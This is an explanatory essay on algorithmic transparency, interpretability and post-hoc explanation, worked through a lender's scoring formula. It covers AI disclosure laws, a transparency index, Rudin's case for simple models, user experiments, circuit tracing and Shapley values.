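Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what an expert with full access to a system might still not know about it. She distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data). Creel treats transparency as a kind of knowledge, whereas here it means the availability of information. Her distinctions are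 useful for disclosure too, because an organisation can disclose an algorithm, its code or the record of a run without disclosing the others.

Climate models show how scientists can lose track of the algorithm. Modellers join separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and over time they add "kludges", local fixes that make the whole model work but have no theoretical basis. The kludges can change what the model computes, so a scientist who knows its tidy written description does not necessarily know its algorithm.

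Creel's example of a structural problem comes from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, used two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, to calculate the same function. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

A run can go wrong even if the algorithm and code are sound. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the program would not reveal this. Creel also discusses the scores that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which often count prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the score will reproduce that bias. To find it, an investigator has to know how the police data came about as well as how the program uses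 them.

All three kinds of problem can occur in our lender's small system. Suppose the published formula gives 4 points per year in a job, but a programmer wrote the code to count only completed years. An applicant in postcode group B with a clean record and two and a half years in her job should score 10 + 10 = 20 and pass. The program gives her 8 + 10 = 18, and the lender refuses her. Someone with the formula but not the code could not find the cause. The false missed payment on our first applicant's file appears only in the record of her own run, not in the formula or the code. So if the lender says it has "disclosed its algorithm", a customer still has to ask whether it has released the formula, the code or the records of individual runs.

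### Published weights and a secret rule

A large language model consists mainly of weights, numbers that set how strongly each of its small computing units affects others. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. This is about as open as a developer can be about the computation itself, since every number is available to inspect.

According to Creel, an observer with the input and the weights could trace the response of each unit in a smaller network and predict the output, but still would not know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Unlike the number 15 in the lender's formula, which is labelled "missed payments", a weight has no label. It links one unit to another, and its effect depends on the rest of the network. If a model had 100 billion weights, a person reading one every second would need more than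 3,000 years to get through them, and would still have no explanation. Such a model's weights are transparent, but a person can barely follow how it gets from input to output.

Published weights let outsiders run experiments, though they don't reveal what data the developer used or whom the model has harmed. If the lender used a model with published weights and also published its instructions to the model, a researcher could submit thousands of invented applications in pairs that differed only in postcode. She could measure how much the postcode mattered without learning how the model used it. Researchers can run similar tests on a closed model through the company's paid service, but the company can change the model or end their access.

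The lender's original formula is the reverse case. It is short enough to fit on a postcard, and anyone who can multiply by four can follow it. But if the lender keeps it secret, it is as opaque to applicants as any neural network. Secrecy is the only cause, so publishing the formula would fix the problem, and our applicant could work out her own 7 points by hand.

The lender may want to keep the rule secret, for example because it fears that competitors will copy it or that applicants will borrow a friend's address in group A. A court or regulator can weigh such reasons against the applicants' interest in knowing the rule. But it should not accept the excuse that the rule is too complex to disclose. That is sometimes plausible for a large model, but it would be false here.

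### Seeing, understanding and power

Ananny and Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One of the main ones is that people may see a system without knowing how it works, and with machine learning this can be true of its builders too. A disclosure also describes a system at one time, and the system may change afterwards. An observer who looks only inside the program can miss how it works with the people and institutions around it. Ananny and Crawford therefore propose holding systems accountable by looking "across" them, rather than favouring accountability that requires looking inside. In the lender's case, this would mean studying what clerks do with the score and where refused applicants go next.

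The other limits are about power. Ananny and Crawford borrow the political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, in which an organisation has to answer for its actions, and "hard" accountability, in which somebody can punish it or demand compensation. Disclosure may produce soft accountability without hard accountability. Disclosure can also conceal information, for instance when an organisation buries one damaging document among thousands of harmless ones. Fox calls transparency "fuzzy" when the information an institution releases is unreliable or does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice.

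Visibility can also harm the people it exposes. Ananny and Crawford mention New York City's eighteenth-century "Lantern Laws", which made enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people carry lamps if they went out after dark without a white person. The authorities wanted to watch people who had no comparable means of watching them. Today, a lender that published its applicants' files to prove its fairness would expose their debts to their neighbours.

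A limit that belongs under both headings is that calls for transparency tend to assume a competent, involved audience that will act on what it sees. Our applicant may lack the skill or time to read a disclosure, or any means of making the lender listen. The argument is historical and conceptual, so it identifies ways transparency can fail but doesn't measure how often each happens.

### What frontier developers have to disclose

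The developers of the most capable AI models now have some legal duties to disclose. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A legislative analysis for the California Assembly describes the bill as focusing on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and classes their developers as "large" if they have annual revenues above $500 million, according to another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025).

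California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage such risks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

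An outsider can therefore learn which catastrophic risks a large developer considered, what it concluded and which rules it promised to follow. The section does not require the company to publish its training data or the materials it used for testing. Companies send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they do not have to publish them. They may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they generally have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. If our lender used one of these models to make its decisions, the refused applicant would probably learn nothing about her case from the report, because an unfair refusal is not a catastrophic risk.

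Most of the information disclosed under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes to a different audience. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

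Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company documents its model and supplies information on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. It also supplies information to "downstream providers", businesses that build the model into their own products. The standard form covers the model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, as The Decoder reports. A firm that wanted to build a loan-assessment product could ask for further details it needed to understand the model's limits, and the company would normally have to supply them within 14 days.

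The public gets much less. The transparency chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation, so a company could keep every promise in the chapter while publishing little more than a contact address for regulators. The AI Act itself does require a public summary of the training content. Under the safety chapter, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists a commitment to send detailed risk reports to the AI Office and to publish summaries "as necessary".

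The chapter also exempts many models released under free and open-source licences, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This treats openness about the model as a partial substitute for documentation, but a downloaded file of weights does not include a description of where the training data came from.

Much of what the public knows about particular models comes from system cards, reports that developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, the risks they tested for and the safeguards they added. California accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A developer can report in a card that a model passed a test, but outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses enough about the test.

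*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but frequently give too little information for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

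### Scores for disclosure

The index by Wan and colleagues is the third edition of a project that began in 2023. It has 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company discloses some item. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six companies, it gathered the information itself, using AI agents to search and checking their findings by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more.

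The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Group in Wan and colleagues' index | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The lack of information on use and effects may matter most to someone worried about harm to the public, because a test before release cannot show what happened afterwards.

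The scores also support the point about published weights, which earn a company only one of the 100 indicators. IBM and AI21 Labs release their main models openly and averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release theirs openly but averaged 30, below the mean for all 13 companies. Anyone could inspect the weights of these three companies' models, but could learn comparatively little about how the companies had made the models or what effects their use had.

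Wan and colleagues say that transparency has deteriorated since 2024, when the average score was 58, up from 37 in 2023. Some of the change in scores probably comes from changes in method. The 2024 rise came largely from a new procedure in which companies submitted reports, and in 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added companies that had never taken part. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score is among the highest.

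Scores on the index also reflect effort, since companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. A low score may mean a company is hiding something or that nobody there thought the exercise was worth the time. Either way, outsiders have less information. The index came out in December 2025, before California's duties took effect, so it cannot show whether those duties have made a difference.

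### The case for disclosure

Disclosure is useful even if most people never read what companies publish, because it makes some kinds of dishonesty riskier. While the lender's rule is secret, the lender can refuse an applicant for any reason and later claim a different one. Once the rule is public, an applicant with three years in her job, one missed payment and a group A address can work out that she has 27 points. If the lender refuses her, she has evidence that it broke its own rule or used different data. California's Act works partly this way. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that has to publish its safety framework also cannot easily weaken it in private and claim that it never promised more.

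Disclosure also lets people study a system without the owner's permission and before anyone complains. A researcher who had the lender's formula could combine it with public data on jobs and addresses to estimate how many people the 20-point postcode gap excludes. No applicant could work that out from her own refusal. Only the researcher needs the skill to do this, so the public's inability to read code is a weak argument for keeping code secret. The cosmologists found the errors in their software because they had two packages to compare. Disclosure alone does not ensure that anyone fixes the problems such studies find.

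One objection is that disclosure can corrupt what it exposes. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen starts from the argument that experts who must give public reasons will be tempted to invent some. Nguyen thinks honest experts may do something worse by acting only on reasons that outsiders can understand, which loses the benefit of their expertise. An experienced loan officer might sense that an unusual business will succeed, but refuse the loan because she cannot defend her judgement on a public form.

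This is a serious objection to making professionals publish every reason for what they do. It has much less force against publishing a fixed scoring rule, which involves no private judgement that publication could distort. The reports of frontier developers fall between these cases, because their safety staff exercise judgement about which dangers to investigate and might prefer tests that are easy to defend in public to ones more likely to find a problem.

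## Interpretability and models a person can follow

A published model can still be impossible to follow, so interpretability is separate from disclosure. Some researchers call a model interpretable if its designers kept it simple enough to follow. Others use "interpretability" to mean working out the mechanism of a trained network that nobody designed to be followed.

### Running a model by hand and reading its parts

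In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties, which he called kinds of transparency. By transparency he meant the opposite of a black box, so these properties belong under interpretability as defined here.

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
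- Decomposability: every input, number and calculation has a meaning that one can put into plain words.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that learned the model from data, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The lender's formula is easy to simulate, because our applicant can do the sum in her head, and easy to take apart, because every piece of it has a plain meaning. Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on where the numbers came from, and a manager may simply have picked them.

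Lipton warns against reading too much into individual weights. When a model learns its weights from data, each weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. Vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the lender had derived its points from past loans, the 20-point gap between postcodes might shrink or disappear once it added income to the form. An applicant who reads the formula can see exactly how it uses her address without knowing what other factors the address stands in for.

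Suppose the lender switches to a rule with 300 inputs in which every pair can interact, so that the points for one input depend on the value of another. A year in a job might be worth 4 points to a tenant and 1 point to a homeowner. There are 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, and adding the 300 individual inputs gives 45,150 terms. At ten seconds a term, the applicant would need about 125 hours to calculate her score.

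The parts are hard to read too, even if every input has a plain label such as "years in current job". Nobody can say how many points a year is worth, because that depends on the other 299 inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, stay readable largely because they leave out interactions. If the model had 300 inputs and no interactions, the applicant could finish the sum in 50 minutes and see how each entry changed her score, although she could hardly keep the whole rule in mind.

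Even after all of this, the model could still be algorithmically transparent. If the lender fitted its 45,150 numbers by ordinary regression on enough data, a statistician could prove that there was one best solution, even though nobody could follow the result.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A person may also be able to follow one decision made by a tree without following the whole tree. If each applicant answers twelve yes-or-no questions, our applicant can retrace her own twelve answers, but the tree may have 4,096 endpoints. If the first question concerns her postcode, she will never see the half of the tree used for applicants who answer it differently. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*,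 Mittelstadt calls understanding a single decision local and understanding the whole model global. He thinks people can grasp a whole model at once only if it is relatively simple.

Later writers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as levels, so that any model a person can simulate also has the other two properties. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the lender labelled its inputs "factor 1", "factor 2" and "factor 3", an applicant could do the sum without knowing what the inputs meant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" for the procedure that turns an input into an output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it in much the same way. A bank that claims algorithmic transparency might therefore mean either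 that it understands how its model learned or that it understands how its model calculates.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should build models people can follow for decisions such as bail, medical treatment and perhaps credit, instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. The explanations she criticises are second, simpler models that imitate the opaque ones. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the organisation could use it instead. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Even if it always agrees, it may rely on different inputs.

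This argument would be much weaker if simple models predicted badly. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim concerns cleaned and prepared structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages and payment records. She says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team more, because they could find errors in the data, fix them and try again.

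Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following rule from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
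3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error on the Florida data. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

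A short rule is easier to dispute. Anyone who reads the first line can see that a man of 19 with a clean record gets a worse prediction than a woman of 19 with the same record, and can object. A short rule also requires fewer entries, so there are fewer chances to make a mistake. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain an error. With three entries, the figure is about 3 per cent.

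According to Rudin, however, COMPAS's documentation indicates that people could follow the model if the company published it. If so, COMPAS is interpretable but not transparent in the terms used here, like the lender's formula while it is secret.

Rudin suggests a legal rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Alongside these proposals, she says she has not yet come across a high-stakes decision that needs a black box. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson go further and doubt that any high-stakes decision needs one.

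One reply is that a simple model may match a complex one only by using inputs that are hard to understand. Lipton had already pointed out that linear models often match deep networks only after engineers have heavily reworked the inputs, and a weight on a reworked input may mean little to anyone. Rudin's claim doesn't rule out this problem, because it applies only once analysts have prepared the data. Her COMPAS comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and a simple learned rule might beat it without matching the best complex one. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at predicting rearrest.

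Another reply is that three rules may predict rearrest as well as COMPAS but could not read an X-ray or translate a letter. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks designers can still build some forms of it into vision models.

Another reply is that people may not need to follow a model that works. Lipton notes that human decision-makers have none of his three properties either, and worries that insisting on them in medicine could delay better care. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity in medical models a problem insofar as it can undermine efforts to make sure a model works beyond the cases it learned from and to help clinicians and machines decide well together. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a simpler model would serve those purposes before giving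 up accuracy for it.

Rudin's case is strongest for decisions like our lender's, which use a table of facts about each person, and much weaker for images and free text. Commercial practice gives the case some support. Lipton notes that FICO, a large American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a fairly simple method, and cited interpretability as a reason. For decisions based on such tables, it seems reasonable to make a company show that an opaque model predicts better than an interpretable one before using it.

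### Do people use a visible model better?

Rudin expects errors to be easier to find in a simple model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people given such a model could predict its outputs and catch its mistakes (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses in advance.

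Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. The four resulting groups saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

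After ten practice flats, each participant with a model assessed twelve more. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Ten were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the flat had. The researchers had invented the more extreme one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

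People who saw the two-input formula were clearly better at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. They did not follow the model's advice on ordinary flats any more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although most people would have done better to accept it. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who could not.

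| Experiment | People recruited | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced all the flats themselves before seeing the model | No significant difference |
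| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only; half the people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also described the eight-input black box to some participants as a "human expert", which made no significant difference to how closely they followed it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at first suspected two causes. A visible formula might distract people from the flat's odd layout. It might also help them guess the model's inflated price, and that guess might then pull their own estimate upwards. In the fourth experiment they dropped the guessing step, and the effect remained unless people saw the warning, which suggests that distraction was at least part of the cause. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and strayed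 furthest from its good advice.

Three experiments with different participants found that people corrected the extreme mistake less, so the finding is fairly robust within this design. However, on the less extreme flat, with two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price, although people who saw a formula made less accurate estimates. The participants were all laypeople, and experienced valuers might have noticed the mistakes. The experiments also used a short paid task and one kind of model, and every mistake involved too many bathrooms.

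The results are evidence against the idea that a clerk will catch more errors if the lender puts the formula on her screen. If a form says that an applicant aged 30 has spent 45 years in her job, a clerk busy checking that 4 × 45 = 180 might overlook the impossible entry. The results are weaker evidence against Rudin's argument that simple models help people who examine them in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used that to invent the flat that their participants misjudged.

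### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a requirement at all. She finds the notion unclear, according to Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), a summary of Krishnan's 2020 paper of the same name. Defining an interpretable model as one people can understand doesn't specify what understanding means, or whether people should understand the prediction, the workings that produced it or the reasons that would justify it.

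She adds that a causal account of an output does not justify it, just as an account of how a person's neurons fired would not justify their answer. Finally, she argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and that there may be better ways to achieve those goals. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

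The complaint about clarity is fair, but writers can meet it by saying which property they mean, as Lipton asked them to when he made a similar complaint. For example, "An applicant can calculate her own score in a minute" is a clear requirement that a regulator could test.

Krishnan is right that causes do not justify. Interpretability helps with finding a cause, and judging it is a separate step of correction.

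Her point about means and ends also has some merit. A researcher could compare refusal rates in the two postcode groups and find a large gap without reading any formula. For the 300-input rule, this might be the only practical way to find the gap. The experiments on flat prices also support her, because a one-sentence warning helped people more than the formula did.

But some faults are hard to find by looking only at a model's outputs. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. In the records, they did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would have seemed to confirm its rating, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first might have made those patients wait. Someone who can read "asthma lowers risk" in the model can see at once that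 something is odd, while someone with a black box could find the fault by entering the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they thought to test asthma.

Simple models are also easier to repair. The lender can remove the postcode gap from the formula by replacing 30 and 10 with a single number. Deleting the postcode from the 300-input rule might achieve little, because other inputs, such as the branch where a customer banks, could carry the same information. So Krishnan's objection applies to valuing interpretability as an end in itself or as proof of fairness, but not to using it to find and fix certain faults.

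### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Krishnan's example of the firing neurons is close to what researchers in mechanistic interpretability study. They try to describe the computation inside a trained network in human terms. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that this field is inspired by neuroscience, while other scientists study language models from outside by varying the prompt, much as behavioural psychologists study people.

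Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published a detailed method for doing this at the AI company Anthropic. It deals with a basic difficulty, which is that a single artificial neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Circuit tracing goes as follows:

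1. Train a substitute. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the original's blocks of neurons, layer by layer. Its units, called features, number in the millions, but training penalises it for using many at once. Only about a hundred are active at each token (a word or piece of a word), and many of them match something a person can name.
2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. The researchers add back whatever the substitute gets wrong as "error" terms. They also freeze the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. On that prompt, the adjusted substitute gives exactly the original's output.
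3. Draw a graph. It links the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activity of the sending feature multiplied by the weight between the two, and the links into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph. Keeping only the most influential points typically removes about nine-tenths of them and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
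5. Label the features. People look at the texts in which a feature is active, give it a name, and group features that play the same part in this prompt.
6. Test the graph on the original. The researchers suppress or reverse a group of features inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one example, the prompt gave the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, and the model supplied "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed features that promote the right initial in the right position, and these fed a feature for saying "DAG". When the researchers reversed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial weakened.

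The test on the original is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output by another route. Rudin's objection to imitations also applies here. Without the error terms, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

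The tests gave the graphs some support. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after such a change, the adjusted substitute and the original responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew through later layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a link that researchers have tested than for the whole chain. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes, puts the share of prompts on which the method yields satisfying insight at about 25 per cent.

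Ameisen and colleagues describe cases where the method fails. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and correctly picked the option with 1945. The graph traced the choice only to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It could not show how the model chose that option, because the choice depended on attention patterns, which the method freezes. The researchers found features that seem to mark the correct answer only after further investigation, and they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. In another case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The method also tends to miss features that matter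 because something has kept them inactive.

A finished graph is also hard to read, because even after pruning it often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes considerable time and effort, and that their published accounts simplify even the part they have understood.

The field was still at an early stage when they wrote. Two months earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had listed what remained unsolved, drawing on researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine described understanding as about the only thing builders of language models had not achieved. In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw such graphs for popular models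 with published weights, and said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps. All these accounts predate the most capable models now in use, and the error rates above apply to one version of one method.

Even partial success would make published weights more useful. Outsiders could once only run experiments on a model whose weights were published. They can now also look for the features behind a particular output, and a regulator could hire people to do this.

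### What a specialist can follow

Mittelstadt lists developers, professionals who work with a system, and the people it affects as separate audiences with different needs. A model can be interpretable to one of these groups but not to the others. In the flat-price experiments, for example, most participants could not see where even a two-input formula would go wrong, though the researchers could.

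The gap is much wider for a neural network. Suppose the lender used a language model to assess applications, and an engineer spent a day tracing our applicant's refusal. After pruning the graph of the model's features and grouping related ones, the engineer finds that features for the postcode fed others that promote the word "refuse", and confirms this by suppressing them. The engineer has learned something important about the cause, but the applicant might learn nothing from the same graph. She doesn't know what a feature is, and she cannot tell whether the engineer labelled it correctly or repeat the test. Publishing the graph would make it transparent without helping her to follow it.

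The engineer can tell the applicant in a sentence that her address counted against her. That may be all she needs, but she has only the engineer's account of the model and has not followed the model herself. Whether the sentence is true depends on the engineer's labels, how well the substitute model matched the original, and what the engineer chose to leave out.

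## Explainability and accounts given after the fact

An explanation is an account given in answer to a question, as when the engineer tells the applicant that her address counted against her. Such an account can be true even if nobody can follow the model it describes. An explanation may still be needed when anyone can follow the model. If our applicant asks why the lender refused her but accepted her brother, somebody has to apply the formula to both of them and point out the entry that made the difference.

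Mittelstadt draws on a long history of work on such questions in the philosophy of science. On one view, a full explanation of an event would give its whole causal history. Everyday explanations select a few causes, and which ones are worth selecting depends on what the person wants to know. Many philosophers also think a "why" question contains a hidden comparison, so explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between their causes. "Why did I score 7 rather than 29?" may therefore need a different answer from "Why did I score 7 rather than 20?"

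The question an explanation needs to answer also depends on who is asking. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the people who build a system may want to know whether it works as intended, while a person affected by its decision may want to know whether it treats her fairly, or what she could do differently next time.

Much research on explainable AI concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. Mittelstadt warns that researchers often use "explanation" for a simplified imitation of a model, which he thinks is better described as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. Post-hoc explanations of decisions like the lender's commonly either divide the score among the applicant's entries or describe a change that would have reversed the decision. The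 lender's formula is simple enough to work out both kinds by hand.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. To explain a model, one treats each input as a participant and the output as the proceeds. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still counts this among the most popular approaches to explaining machine learning. It works as follows:

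1. Choose a reference group and find its average score. Suppose our lender's applicants average 12 points for their jobs, −3 for missed payments and 20 for their postcodes, which makes 29.
2. Replace the group's entries with the applicant's own, one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes the average score.
3. Do this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes that belong to each entry.

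In symbols, the share of entry j is

share of j = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of entries, and the sum runs over all n! orders of them. S is the set of entries that come before j in a given order, and v(S) is the average score when the entries in S are the applicant's and the rest come from the reference group.

Because the lender's formula only adds and subtracts, the order makes no difference, and each share is the weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average. The average applicant has 0.2 missed payments and this applicant has one, so her share for missed payments is −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12. Her postcode earns 10 points against an average of 20, so its share is −10. She has been in her job for three years, which is the average, so the share for time in the job is 0. The shares add up to −22, the difference between her 7 points and the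 average of 29.

The order matters when inputs interact. If a missed payment lowered the score by 25 points in group B but only 15 in group A, our applicant would score −3, while someone in group A with three years in a job and a clean record would score 42. If we start from 42 and add the missed payment first, the score falls by 15 points, and changing the postcode then lowers it by 30. In the opposite order, the postcode lowers it by 20 and the missed payment by 25. The averages are −20 for the missed payment and −25 for the postcode. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many orders to try, so SHAP, a widely used software package, estimates the shares from a sample.

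The appeal of this method is partly mathematical. According to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), no other method satisfies four conditions that seem reasonable for dividing up credit. Two of them are that the shares must account for the whole output and that an input unconnected to the output must get nothing.

### Compared with whom?

The mathematics does not determine which reference group to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that one model can have many Shapley values, depending on how the analyst uses the model and the training data and on what the explanation is for. The table shows our applicant's Shapley values if the lender compares her only with people in postcode group B, assuming they have the same average job and payment records as everyone else.

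| Entry | Her points | Average, all applicants | Her share | Average, group B | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | −12 | −3 | −12 |
| Postcode | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 29 | −22 | 19 | −12 |

She lost 10 points because of her postcode compared with all applicants, but none compared with people in her own group, who all get the same 10 points for it. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she scored less than applicants in general, and the second explains why she scored less than her neighbours. A lender that reported only the second would be telling the truth, but she would see no sign of the postcode rule.

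American lenders have a similar choice. Regulation B, a federal rule, requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, usually no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official commentary suggests two ways to find these reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. If most of the applicants our lender narrowly passed were from group B, the postcode would be a leading reason under the first method but would hardly register under the second. The paper adds that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

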